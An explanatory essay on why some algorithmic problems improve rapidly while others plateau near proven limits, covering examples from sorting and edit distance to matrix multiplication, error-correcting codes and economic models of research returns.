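# When algorithmic problems improve fast and when they level off near the optimum

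## What counts as progress on an algorithmic problem

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a clearly stated problem, such as putting a list of names in order or finding the shortest route between two towns. Algorithmic progress happens when somebody finds a procedure that does the same job in fewer steps, so the same computer can do more work. For some problems, researchers have cut the number of steps a millionfold or more within a few years, while for others a method from the 1940s is still essentially the best there is.

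### Two textbook cases

The maximum subarray problem is to find the largest total of any unbroken stretch in a list of numbers, some of them negative. In the list 4, −6, 5, −1, 3, −8, 2, the best stretch is 5, −1, 3, with a total of 7. In *Algorithm Design Techniques*, Bentley (1984) describes how Ulf Grenander of Brown University encountered the problem while working on pattern recognition in digitized pictures, and how he improved on the obvious program. That program adds up the numbers between every possible start and end, so its work grows as n³ for a list of n numbers. Grenander reduced this to n² by computing each stretch's total from the total of the stretch one number shorter.

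In 1977 he described the problem to Michael Shamos, who overnight devised a method whose number of steps grows as n log n. (The logarithm is the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1, about 20 for a million.) Shamos and Bentley thought this was probably the fastest method possible. A few days later Shamos gave a seminar, and the statistician Jay Kadane, who attended, took less than a minute to design a method that reads the list once, from left to right. It keeps two totals, the largest found so far and the largest of any stretch ending at the current number, and resets the second to zero whenever it turns negative.

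Bentley timed the programs on a minicomputer of the day and extrapolated that, for a list of a million numbers, the n³ program would take 108,000 years and Kadane's linear-time program 33 seconds. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) credit Grenander's step from n³ to n² with a millionfold improvement at that size, since n³ divided by n² is n. By the same arithmetic, going from n³ to n is a trillionfold improvement.

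Comparison sorting is the task of putting n items in order when the only permitted operation is comparing two of them. Mergesort, which John von Neumann invented in 1945, breaks the list into single items and merges them into longer and longer sorted runs. Each round of merging handles all n items and there are about log n rounds, so the number of steps is proportional to n log n. Sherry and Thompson count 18 algorithms for this task, and none has a running time that grows more slowly with n than mergesort's.

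### Bounds and headroom

An algorithmic problem is a task with a fixed statement and a measure of success, such as training a program to label photographs with a set accuracy. An algorithm family is all the known algorithms that solve the same problem.

Computer scientists compare algorithms in a family by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n, which they write in big-O notation. A simple method of alphabetizing n file names might take 0.5(n² + n) steps, or 500,500 for a thousand files. Big-O notation keeps only the fastest-growing term and drops constant factors, so this becomes O(n²). Formally, an algorithm runs in O(f(n)) time if, for some constant c and all large enough n, it takes at most c times f(n) steps.

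Ignoring constants is often reasonable because a better growth rate can outweigh even a huge difference in them. Bentley tested this by running a finely tuned n³ program for maximum subarray on a Cray-1 supercomputer and Kadane's method in interpreted BASIC on a TRS-80 home computer. The Cray's constant was six and a half million times smaller, but the home computer was just as fast on a list of about 2,500 numbers. For a million numbers, the home computer would take 5.4 hours and the Cray 95 years. One celebrated line of matrix multiplication algorithms, however, has such huge constants that Sherry and Thompson know of no working implementation.

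The upper bound for a problem is the number of steps its best known algorithm takes. A lower bound, written with Ω as in Ω(n log n), is a number of steps that no algorithm can beat, including ones nobody has invented yet. *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021) gives the standard argument for sorting. A list of n items can arrive in n! different orders (n × (n−1) × … × 1), and a correct method has to tell them all apart. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. The method therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which grows as n log n. For a million items, that is about 18.5 million comparisons, and mergesort never needs more than about 19 million.

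Headroom is the distance between the best known method and the limit, whether or not anyone knows where the limit is. Mergesort's headroom, counted in comparisons, is under 3 per cent. A problem with this little room for improvement has reached its near-optimal frontier.

Maximum subarray also has little room left for improvement. Any correct method must look at all n numbers, since a number it skipped might be enormous, and Kadane's method looks at each one once. The naive method for maximum subarray was far from optimal, but better methods closed the gap almost at once, whereas sorting had a near-optimal method before there were many computers to run it on.

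A lower bound holds only for a stated model of computation, which lists the operations an algorithm may use. The sorting bound assumes that an algorithm can order items only by comparing them. If the items are whole numbers from a small range, a program can instead count how often each one occurs and sort them in a number of steps proportional to n.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Progress is harder to measure in machine learning because solutions are approximate, there is no clear equivalent of input size n, and for most skills nobody can prove how little computation would suffice. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) address this by holding performance fixed and comparing how much computation, or compute, different methods need to reach it.

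Their main case is AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that set off the current wave of interest in the technique. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, its five best guesses included the right label 79.1 per cent of the time. According to OpenAI, where both researchers worked, training AlexNet to that score took 3.1 teraflop/s-days (a teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations a second for a whole day). EfficientNet, a network from 2019, reached the same score with 0.069. The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two, about 44, which means the new method needs about one forty-fourth of the compute to match the old method's result.

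Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define the same quantity by starting from equal compute. They measure how much better the new method scores than the old one, then estimate how much compute the old one would have needed to match it. If it would have needed five times as much, the gain is 5.

The two directions can give different results, because a gain need not be the same at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared LSTMs, an older kind of language model, with the Transformers that replaced them. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a lenient target for prediction error and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. Similarly, replacing a textbook algorithm that takes n steps with one that takes log₂ n steps is a gain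 of 2 when n is 4 and 4 when n is 16.

Small changes to the target can also change the measured gain. AlexNet reached 78.8 per cent after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and the remaining 28 added only 0.3 points. Hernandez and Brown note that if its makers had stopped at 62, the measured gain would have been a factor of 30 instead of 44.

### How the measure bends the curve

Most published progress in AI is reported as percentage accuracy, which cannot exceed 100. Hernandez and Brown point out that a rise from 94.99 to 99.99 per cent is much more impressive than one from 89 to 94, although both are five points, because the first cuts errors about 500-fold and the second cuts them by less than half.

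Suppose a method's error rate halves every year. The last column below gives the number of consecutive steps it has a 50% chance of completing without a mistake.

| Year | Accuracy | Points gained | Error rate | Steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | – | 20% | 3 |
| 1 | 90% | 10 | 10% | 7 |
| 2 | 95% | 5 | 5% | 14 |
| 3 | 97.5% | 2.5 | 2.5% | 27 |
| 4 | 98.75% | 1.25 | 1.25% | 55 |

A field's progress appears to slow when plotted as accuracy, but it forms a straight line when plotted as the error rate on a logarithmic scale. The number of steps doubles every year.

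The right measure of progress depends on what one wants from the method. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) imagine two software engineers who use AI agents to write code. One checks the work every few hours and wants each chunk to be correct, so the gains for that engineer level off near 100 per cent. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task and keeps benefiting. They also warn that staying on a straight trend line can take a lot of compute. Under one standard estimate of how language models improve with scale, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute.

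Error rates can level off as well. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) notes that some test items have wrong labels, so even a perfect model could not score 100 per cent. If 2 per cent of the answer key is wrong, the measured error rate will stall near 2 per cent however good the models get.

Measuring progress by the cost of reaching a fixed score avoids the limit set by a test's maximum score. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of scoring 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. It fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. Across five benchmarks, they found that the price of a given score fell 13-fold a year. The decline slows over time, from 66 per cent a quarter when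 a score is first reached to 32 per cent a quarter two years later.

Price declines also reflect cheaper chips and thinner profit margins as well as better algorithms, and they depend heavily on whose prices one follows. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built an index from the posted prices of 3,208 models. Prices fell by about 10 per cent a year under the method that statistical agencies use for software, which follows the same product over time. They fell by about half when adjusted for the quality of the models on sale. The price per completed task stopped falling because newer models work through much more text before they answer. Zhu's figures probably differ from the 13-fold decline in part because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu's index covers the broader market.

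### Four reasons for a flat curve

When progress on a problem stops, the best known method may already be optimal. This is true of comparison sorting and apparently of many other problems. Sherry and Thompson found little or no improvement in about half of the textbook families they surveyed, and Liu found most families already at their limit. If a method is optimal, more work won't improve on it unless the problem's assumptions change, as they do when the tallying method sorts small whole numbers without comparing them.

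A curve may also be flat because hardly anybody is working on the problem. Kadane found a faster method for maximum subarray only days after Shamos's, when he first heard about the problem. In between, the problem had looked finished because researchers had just shown that several similar ones need n log n steps. Where neglect is the cause, attention should bring quick and possibly large gains.

Progress is much less predictable when a problem is hard and able people are stuck on it. Grenander's original problem was to find the rectangle with the largest total in a two-dimensional grid of numbers. Bentley reported that eight years after Grenander posed it, nobody knew how fast a method could be, and the known methods were so slow that Grenander had given up on that approach to recognizing patterns. In such a case there may be plenty of room for improvement, but more of the same effort achieves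 little of it, and the idea needed for the rest could come next year or never.

When the best known running time for a problem stops improving, the lack of progress doesn't show whether the algorithm is optimal or researchers have failed to find a better one. Edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one string into another, is an example. Researchers had an O(n²) algorithm by 1968, but nobody proved a matching lower bound until 2015, when two teams did so by assuming a conjecture that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

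Finally, the gains may be real but not show up on the chart. Big-O comparisons leave out improvements from spreading the same work over many processors or using less memory, and when accuracy is near 100 per cent, even a large cut in error raises it by only a fraction of a percentage point. In such cases, it is sensible to forecast that the old trend will continue and will reappear once somebody plots the right quantity.

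A line of AI research that nobody has explored has no progress curve to examine, so forecasters have to guess how it would begin. It might start with large gains in quick succession, as maximum subarray did, or with slow progress over a long period, and forecasters disagree sharply about which to expect.

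## What mathematical lower bounds say about the room left

When algorithms for a problem stop improving, only a lower bound can settle whether they are near the optimum or researchers are just stuck. For a few problems, a simple counting argument proves a lower bound. For most others, computer scientists have relied on unproved assumptions, and several of the most widely used ones turned out to be false in the autumn of 2026.

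### Why sorting needs n log n comparisons

Suppose a program has to sort three items, a, b and c, and can only check which of two items is smaller. We can draw its possible steps as a tree. The first comparison, say a with b, is at the top. Each of its two results has a branch leading to the next comparison, and so on until the program stops with the items in order. Three items can arrive in six different orders, so the tree needs at least six endpoints. A tree that is two comparisons deep has at most four, so any program that sorts three items must sometimes make at least three comparisons.

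For n items, the same reasoning gives a lower bound of log₂(n!) comparisons. At least half the factors in n! are n/2 or larger, so n! is at least (n/2)^(n/2). Its logarithm is therefore at least (n/2) log₂(n/2), which grows as n log n.

| Items | Possible orders | Tree bound | True minimum | Mergesort, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 24 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 120 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
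| 8 | 40,320 | 16 | 16 | 17 |
| 12 | 479,001,600 | 29 | 30 | 33 |

The tree bound is exact for up to 11 items and slightly too low for 12. Twenty-nine comparisons could tell apart 537 million orders, which is more than 12 items have, but in 1965 Mark Wells showed by computer search that no program can split the possibilities evenly enough to sort 12 items in 29 comparisons. So a proved lower bound is never above the true minimum but can be below it.

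The argument works because sorting has so many possible outputs. It is almost useless for a problem like edit distance, because the answer for two strings of n letters is a whole number between 0 and n, and about log₂ n yes-or-no results are enough to identify it. The program also has to read both strings, which takes about n steps, but that is still far below the n² steps that the standard method takes.

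### Bounds that rest on an assumption

Taras Vintsyuk published a quadratic method for aligning sequences in 1968, for speech recognition. It fills in a table with a row for each letter of one string and a column for each letter of the other. For edit distance, each cell holds the fewest edits needed to turn the first i letters of one string into the first j letters of the other. The program computes each cell from three neighbouring cells. Two strings of 100,000 letters need 10 billion cells.

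In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that no algorithm can do much better unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is false. SETH is about satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. The formula is a list of clauses with at most k variables each, and every clause needs at least one variable set the right way. Trying every setting of n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. According to SETH, no algorithm can cut that exponent by a fixed percentage for every k. For example, an exponent of 0.99n would be too small for some k.

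The link to strings goes through an intermediate problem called orthogonal vectors. The variables of a 60-variable formula can be split into two groups of 30, each with about a billion possible settings. Each setting is turned into a row of 0s and 1s, with a 1 for every clause that the setting fails to satisfy on its own. Two settings, one from each group, satisfy the whole formula if no clause has a 1 in both rows. The orthogonal vectors problem is to find such a pair. Checking every row in one list against every row in the other takes about 2⁶⁰ steps, as many as trying every setting of the 60 variables. A method that took N^1.9 steps for lists of N rows would need about 2⁵⁷, and it would save the same 5 per cent in the exponent at every size, which would contradict SETH. Backurs and Indyk found a way to encode the two lists as two long strings whose edit distance shows whether a suitable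 pair exists. A much faster algorithm for edit distance would therefore give a much faster one for satisfiability.

In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*, a post on their computational complexity blog, Fortnow and Gasarch (2016) conceded that nobody could be completely confident in SETH. But they thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon, so they took it as a sign that a faster method for edit distance would be extremely hard to find.

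The hypothesis lasted another ten years, until OpenAI published an algorithm in late October 2026 that its AI had found. The algorithm solves satisfiability for any fixed clause length in about 2^(c·n·log log n/√log n) steps, where c is a constant. Because √log n grows faster than log log n, the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. This refutes both SETH and the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), under which the exponent must be at least some fixed fraction of n.

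Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) point out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the results derived from these hypotheses may still be true. Orthogonal vectors could still need quadratic time even though satisfiability is easier than people thought, and Backurs and Indyk's encoding would then still give the quadratic lower bound for edit distance. So far, no exact algorithm for edit distance seems to have beaten quadratic time by a power of n. Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, derives the same lower bound from a different unproved hypothesis about satisfiability, but that hypothesis is new and has had far less scrutiny than SETH had.

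Earlier the same month, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) had disproved two other standard assumptions. Researchers had long believed that 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero, needs about n² steps, and that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network needs about n³. The paper gives algorithms that take n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps.

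The reasons for believing the old bounds were never very strong. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) reproduces an unpublished draft from two years earlier, in which the main evidence is that many people had tried each problem and failed. Each problem also had 15 to 20 equivalent problems, so a faster algorithm for any of them would have sped up all the rest. But the people who failed may have shared the same blind spots, so their failures may not have been independent. Nick Fischer (2026) writes in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* that all the refutations came from algebraic algorithms. Fischer added another with the help of ChatGPT, and lists dozens of papers whose lower bounds have now lost their basis.

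So far, though, the practical gains are tiny. For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM cuts the running time by about 1 per cent, even if we ignore constant factors. It would halve the running time only for a list of 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe. The satisfiability algorithm is even further from practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it is just an exhaustive search for any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

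These problems may therefore still be close to their limits in practice, but researchers have lost their main reason for thinking so. A first improvement of 0.0008 in an exponent doesn't show how large the next one will be. Fischer says such hypotheses are meant to show researchers where to concentrate their efforts. These hypotheses are a more reliable guide to which problems are equally hard than to how much algorithms can still improve.

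### Error-correcting codes and the Shannon limit

In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a maximum rate for reliable communication, called its capacity. Below that rate, a sender can make errors as rare as desired by adding the right redundancy to the message. Above it, no scheme can. For a radio channel with ordinary background noise, the capacity in bits per second is B log₂(1 + S/N), where B is the bandwidth in hertz and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. With a bandwidth of a million hertz and a signal 15 times as strong as the noise, the capacity is 4 million bits per second. Shannon's proof showed that good codes exist but gave no practical way to decode them.

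Engineers measure their distance from this limit in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which 3 decibels is a factor of two and 10 is a factor of ten. Consider a code that transmits two bits for each bit of the message, using two signal levels. At capacity, the energy per message bit must be about 0.2 decibels above the noise level. Without a code, a sender needs about 9.6 decibels to keep errors to one bit in 100,000, nearly nine times as much energy. By the 1980s, the codes used on deep-space probes were 2 to 3 decibels from the limit.

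In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes, which reached that error rate at 0.7 decibels, half a decibel from the limit. The sender encodes the message twice, the second time with its bits in a scrambled order. The receiver has two decoders, one for each version. Each decoder estimates how likely every bit is to be a 1 and passes its estimates to the other, which uses them to improve its own. After 18 rounds, almost all the errors were gone.

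Robert Gallager had already invented a similarly good method, low-density parity-check codes, around 1960. These codes protect a message with many simple checks, each on only a few bits, and a decoder recovers the message by passing probabilities between bits and checks. The computers of the time were too weak to run the codes on long messages, and most of the field forgot them until the mid-1990s. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues designed one with a theoretical gap of 0.0045 decibels to the Shannon limit. In simulation it came within 0.04 decibels, using less than 1 per cent more power than the minimum.

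Hardly any room is left on that measure, but the result took blocks of 10 million bits, far too long for a phone call. Codes for short messages face a stricter limit because random noise averages out less over fewer bits. Digital satellite television uses blocks of 64,800 bits and operates roughly 0.7 to 1 decibel from capacity.

For 45 years, engineers could use the limit to calculate exactly how much improvement was still possible, but not to predict when it would come. Then a single idea closed most of the gap.

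### What a proof of optimality can leave out

Even a proved bound applies only to one exact statement of a problem. Dijkstra's algorithm, from the 1950s, finds the shortest routes from a starting point to every other point in a network. It always takes the nearest unfinished point next, so it finishes the points in order of distance, which amounts to sorting them. With a good data structure, it takes about m + n log n steps for n points and m links.

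In 2024 Bernhard Haeupler and colleagues proved that a version of Dijkstra's algorithm is universally optimal. For any network layout, no other algorithm can beat it by more than a constant factor on worst-case link lengths. A year later Ran Duan and four co-authors published an algorithm that takes about m(log n)^(2/3) steps on a network with m links and n points, which is faster than Dijkstra's on large networks with few links per point.

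These results are compatible because the 2024 proof is about listing the points in order of distance, whereas Duan and colleagues only compute the distances. In a network where the start links directly to every other point and there are no other links, reading off the n distances takes n steps, but sorting them takes n log n steps. On general networks, Duan and colleagues' algorithm looks a few links ahead to find a small set of points that many of the remaining routes pass through, so it doesn't have to keep the whole list in order. For a network of a million points with a few links each, the formula improves by a factor of about 2.7, which differences in constant factors could easily outweigh.

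The quadratic barrier for edit distance applies only to exact answers. *Edit Distance Approximation* (2026) describes a subquadratic algorithm that approximates the distance within a factor of three, and earlier algorithms run in nearly linear time with a larger error.

The barrier also concerns only the worst case, and real inputs are often much easier. Algorithms from the 1980s can compute edit distance in about n + d² steps, where d is the distance. For two stretches of DNA that are 100,000 letters long and differ in 100 places, that is about 110,000 steps instead of 10 billion. Sorting has easy cases too. Python's sorting routine first looks for runs that are already in order, so it handles a sorted list of n items with n − 1 comparisons.

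Lower bounds can also mislead when they cover only some kinds of algorithm. In Fischer's problem, for example, one has a list of all the trios among n people who have worked together, and wants to find four people of whom every three appear on the list. The obvious method checks about n⁴ groups. One can also turn the search into a sum over four tables of numbers, and in 2022 Per Austrin, Petteri Kaski and Kaie Kubjas proved that a broad class of algebraic methods, which combine the tables in a fixed order, can't beat n⁴. Fischer's algorithm splits the sum into many parts and, for each part, uses whichever of two orders takes fewer steps. It takes n^3.99999 steps in total. The 2022 theorem still holds, because it covers only methods with a fixed order, but it is no longer a reason to think that n⁴ is the limit.

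### Matrix multiplication

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices, or square tables of numbers, is one of the most common operations in computing. Each of the n² entries in the result is a sum of n products, so the schoolbook method takes about n³ steps. Any method must write down all n² entries, so it needs at least about n² steps. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power of n that is enough. For over fifty years, researchers could prove only that ω lay between 2 and the best known upper bound.

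Volker Strassen made the first improvement in 1969 by multiplying two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can themselves be blocks of a larger matrix, so the method also works on them, repeatedly. For matrices with 1,024 rows, ten rounds of halving reduce the number of multiplications from 1.07 billion to 282 million. The exponent falls to log₂ 7, about 2.807.

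Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?*, list the later records for the exponent of matrix multiplication. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd reached 2.376 in 1990. Over the next 34 years, researchers lowered it by less than 0.005, to 2.371339, and in August 2026 an AI system from Google DeepMind reached 2.371177. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that 2.25 is possible, at least for complex numbers, which include the real numbers. Before that proof, the records would have looked to an outsider as if they were levelling off near the limit.

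Seven weeks later OpenAI published a matching lower bound, which shows that the exponent ω is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that the lower bound surprised him more than the algorithm, because he had expected any proof that ω exceeds 2 to be about as hard as some of the deepest problems in the field. Many of his colleagues had been extremely confident that ω was 2.

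Most experts had therefore overestimated the room left in this problem, though they had underestimated it for 3SUM. Only about a third of the apparent gap between 2 and 2.371 could be closed, and one new approach closed all of that third. No algorithm can close the rest. Neither the 36 years of tiny gains nor the consensus about the final answer was a good guide to how much room there was.

The exponent leaves out the constants. Strassen's method needs extra additions and memory and loses some numerical accuracy, so it is worth using only for fairly large matrices, if at all. The methods from 1990 onwards use such enormous building blocks that they would be faster than simpler ones only on matrices too large for any computer. OpenAI's argument for 2.25 initially didn't specify an algorithm, but *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) has since given an explicit one,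 in the same style as Strassen's, whose exponent can be made arbitrarily close to 2.25. Ignoring constants, going from n³ to n^2.25 would be a thousandfold improvement for matrices with 10,000 rows, but the exponent alone doesn't show how much of this a real program could achieve. The constants could also be easier to improve than the exponent, since no comparable proof limits them.

AI systems have also changed the known limits for two other basic operations. The fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal of N samples into its frequencies, had taken about N log N steps since the 1960s. In November OpenAI proved matching upper and lower bounds close to N√log N on the number of linear operations needed. For a million samples, this is about 4.5 times fewer operations, ignoring constants and smaller terms.

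In 1971, Arnold Schönhage and Strassen conjectured that two n-digit binary numbers could be multiplied in n log n steps, but no one found such an algorithm until 2019. Fortnow and Gasarch note that the formula looked neat enough to be the final answer. OpenAI's system beat n log n by a factor of (log n)^κ, with κ = 2^−82, and others soon raised κ to 2^−14.38. For million-digit numbers, even the better version saves only about 0.014 per cent of the steps, ignoring constant factors.

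### VP ≠ VNP

In November 2026 AI systems also proved a limit that researchers had sought since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent of a matrix, which is a sum of products. Each product multiplies one number from each row, with no two from the same column, and the sum includes every possible choice. The determinant is the same sum except that half the products are subtracted. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) uses the example of a three-by-three matrix containing the numbers 1 to 9 in order. Its determinant is 0 and its permanent is 450.

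The minus signs make the determinant far easier to compute. Adding a multiple of one row to another leaves a determinant unchanged, so a program can turn most entries into zeros and finish in about n³ steps. The permanent lacks this property, and the best known methods for computing it take roughly 2ⁿ steps. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method using only addition and multiplication can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of n. This conjecture is written VP ≠ VNP, where VP is the class of formulas that such methods can compute efficiently and VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent.

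On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of lower bounds, which Aaronson (2026) compares in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. In Anthropic's, the number of operations is at least e to the power c(log n)^(4/3) for some constant c, or equivalently n to the power c(log n)^(1/3). The exponent of n grows very slowly as n increases but eventually exceeds any fixed number. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3 and is slightly weaker.

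These bounds are still far below the number of operations the best known method needs. For a matrix with 100 rows, Anthropic's formula with c = 1 gives about 2,100 operations, fewer than the 10,000 entries in the matrix. The best known method needs around 10³⁰. The proof therefore rules out an efficient method of this kind for large enough matrices, but leaves room for enormous improvements at any size people might use.

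The bound also assumes that an algorithm can only add and multiply. As Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains, such an algorithm has to produce the right formula whatever the input numbers are, while an ordinary computer can work on the individual 0s and 1s in any way. Working on those digits might allow a shortcut for permanents, just as a tally can sort small whole numbers without comparing them. For the same reason, the proof doesn't settle P versus NP, the corresponding question for ordinary computers.

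## Models of why returns to research fall or stay high

Progress on a problem has to stop at a lower bound, but it often slows long before that. Between 1990 and 2024, researchers lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication by less than 0.005, even though it was still about 0.12 above the limit of 2.25 that OpenAI proved in 2026. Economists noticed similar slowdowns in farming and industry decades ago, and their models show how returns to research can shrink even when no limit is near.

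### Research as repeated draws

From 1880, plant breeders in Barbados crossed sugarcane at random, grew the seedlings and kept the best. They released ten important commercial varieties between 1902 and 1912, but only one between 1914 and 1928. In *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (1976), Evenson and Kislev describe this kind of work as drawing numbers at random from a fixed distribution and keeping the highest. The higher the best number so far, the more draws it takes to beat it.

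How fast the returns fall depends on how common very good ideas are. The table gives the expected quality of the best idea for three distributions. In the uniform distribution, every quality between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The exponential distribution has no maximum, but the chance of exceeding a given quality shrinks by the same proportion with each extra unit of quality. In the Pareto distribution used here, the chance of exceeding quality x is 1/x², so outstanding ideas are much less rare.

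| Ideas tried | Uniform | Exponential (mean 1) | Pareto (1/x²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 2.93 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 5.19 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 7.49 | 56.1 |

The uniform column is n/(n + 1), which approaches the ceiling of 1. The exponential column is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, and each tenfold increase in effort adds about 2.3. In the Pareto column, each tenfold increase multiplies the result by about 3.2, the square root of 10.

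The number of improvements is the same in all three cases. Each of the first n ideas is equally likely to be the best of them, so the nth idea sets a record with probability 1/n. The first thousand ideas produce about 7.5 records on average, and the second thousand only 0.7. The distributions differ in how much each record improves on the last. On average, a new record halves the remaining distance to the ceiling in the uniform case, adds 1 in the exponential case, and beats the old record by a fixed percentage in the Pareto case.

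This gives a simple test of the model. If the second thousand attempts at a problem produce about as many records as the first thousand, researchers can't be making independent draws from a fixed distribution. They may be building on each other's work, or they may know where to look. Kadane, for example, found the fastest method for maximum subarray in under a minute, which suggests he wasn't sampling at random.

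The slowdown in the uniform column also depends on how progress is measured. If the column lists a method's accuracy, the method's error rate still falls nearly tenfold with each tenfold increase in effort.

Research can also stop for economic reasons. With exponential draws, the thousand-and-first idea is expected to add about a thousandth as much as the first. Once that gain is worth less than a trial costs, it makes sense to stop, even though further progress is possible. Evenson and Kislev show that research in their model eventually reaches this point without new basic knowledge.

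### New ideas to draw from

In Barbados, the slowdown ended when the breeders began choosing parent plants for particular traits in 1929. Over the next ten years, the new method produced 14 commercially important varieties. The first five took about 1,800 seedlings each and the next nine about 2,700, so returns were already falling again. But the old programme, still running at the same station, needed 13,000 seedlings for each success.

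Evenson and Kislev therefore distinguish applied research, which draws from a distribution, from basic research, which improves the distribution or finds a new one. If both continue at constant rates, technology in use eventually improves at the same rate as basic knowledge. More applied research puts that technology further ahead of basic knowledge but doesn't raise its long-run rate of improvement.

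Recent experiments with AI systems show a similar pattern on a small scale. *Idea Search* (2026) tested a system that writes and revises programs for merging data from different cell-biology experiments. Its average score levelled off at 0.678, but reached 0.697 when the researchers had it draw on ideas extracted from its earlier solutions. This is a modest gain on one task with one language model. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) compares searches on an automated machine-learning research task. A larger search budget led to a better plateau, but a search restricted to a fixed set of options still fell short of one that could open up new regions.

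Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, used the draws model to explain why US inventors received about 40,000 patents in 1915, 1950 and 1985, although the number of researchers had grown greatly. If a patent is a record, a steady number of patents is expected, because a growing number of tries offsets the falling chance that any one of them succeeds. Productivity also kept growing at a roughly constant percentage rate. The working paper behind the article, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), proves that a constant flow of records can produce such growth only if the distribution is Pareto.

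Later patent data count against this version. The US granted 390,000 patents in 2019, about half of them to foreign inventors. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) notes that under Kortum's model, the increase in patents should have made the economy grow about eight times as fast, which didn't happen. Changes in patent law may explain part of the increase, but the number of breakthrough patents, identified by how much their text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, also grew more than 20-fold over the twentieth century.

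Jones instead models ideas as combinations of ingredients. If a recipe can include or omit each of N ingredients, there are 2ᴺ possible recipes. Suppose the quality of each recipe is drawn from an exponential distribution, so that the expected best grows only with the logarithm of the number of recipes. Ten ingredients give 1,024 recipes and an expected best of 7.5. Twenty give about a million recipes and a best of 14.4, and forty give about a trillion and a best of 28.3. Doubling the number of ingredients therefore roughly doubles the quality of the best recipe, even without a heavy-tailed distribution.

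Nobody can test a trillion recipes, and the economist George Akerlof is said to have objected that most combinations are useless, like chicken ice cream. Jones replies that researchers can discard bad combinations quickly, as chess grandmasters do with bad moves. It would count against the model if the number of valuable new ideas stayed flat for decades while productivity kept growing by a constant percentage. If the model applies to algorithm research, a new technique that combines well with many existing ones could be worth far more than its own direct gain.

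### Designs whose parts depend on one another

Some technologies are hard to improve because changing one part forces changes to others. In a neural network, for example, a new architecture often needs a different learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the network. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) model this in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, using a design with several components, each with its own cost. For each attempt at innovation, the model picks a component at random and draws new costs for it and for every component that depends on it. It keeps the change only if the total cost of those components falls.

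Let d be the number of components that each change affects, including the one picked. After many attempts t, the cost of the whole design falls in proportion to

t^(−1/(γd)),

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. If every cost between 0 and a maximum is equally likely, γ is 1. Cutting the cost in half then takes twice as many attempts in total if the components are independent, eight times as many if each change affects three, and 64 times as many if it affects six.

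The reason is that several draws have to turn out well together. Once costs are a tenth of their original level, the chance that one new draw is an improvement is a tenth of what it was. If three components have to change at once, the chance that their total improves is a thousandth of what it was. The number of components in the whole design doesn't affect the long-run rate, so a large system can improve quickly if its parts are independent enough.

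In real designs, some components have more connections than others. A component can improve through a change to itself or to any component that affects it, so its pace depends on the easiest of these routes. Eventually the slowest-improving component accounts for most of the remaining cost. McNerney and colleagues simulated designs with seven components. When four were equally slow to improve, the total cost fell fairly smoothly. When one was much slower than the rest, the cost stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly. A long plateau in this model may therefore mean that a single component is limiting improvement in the whole design.

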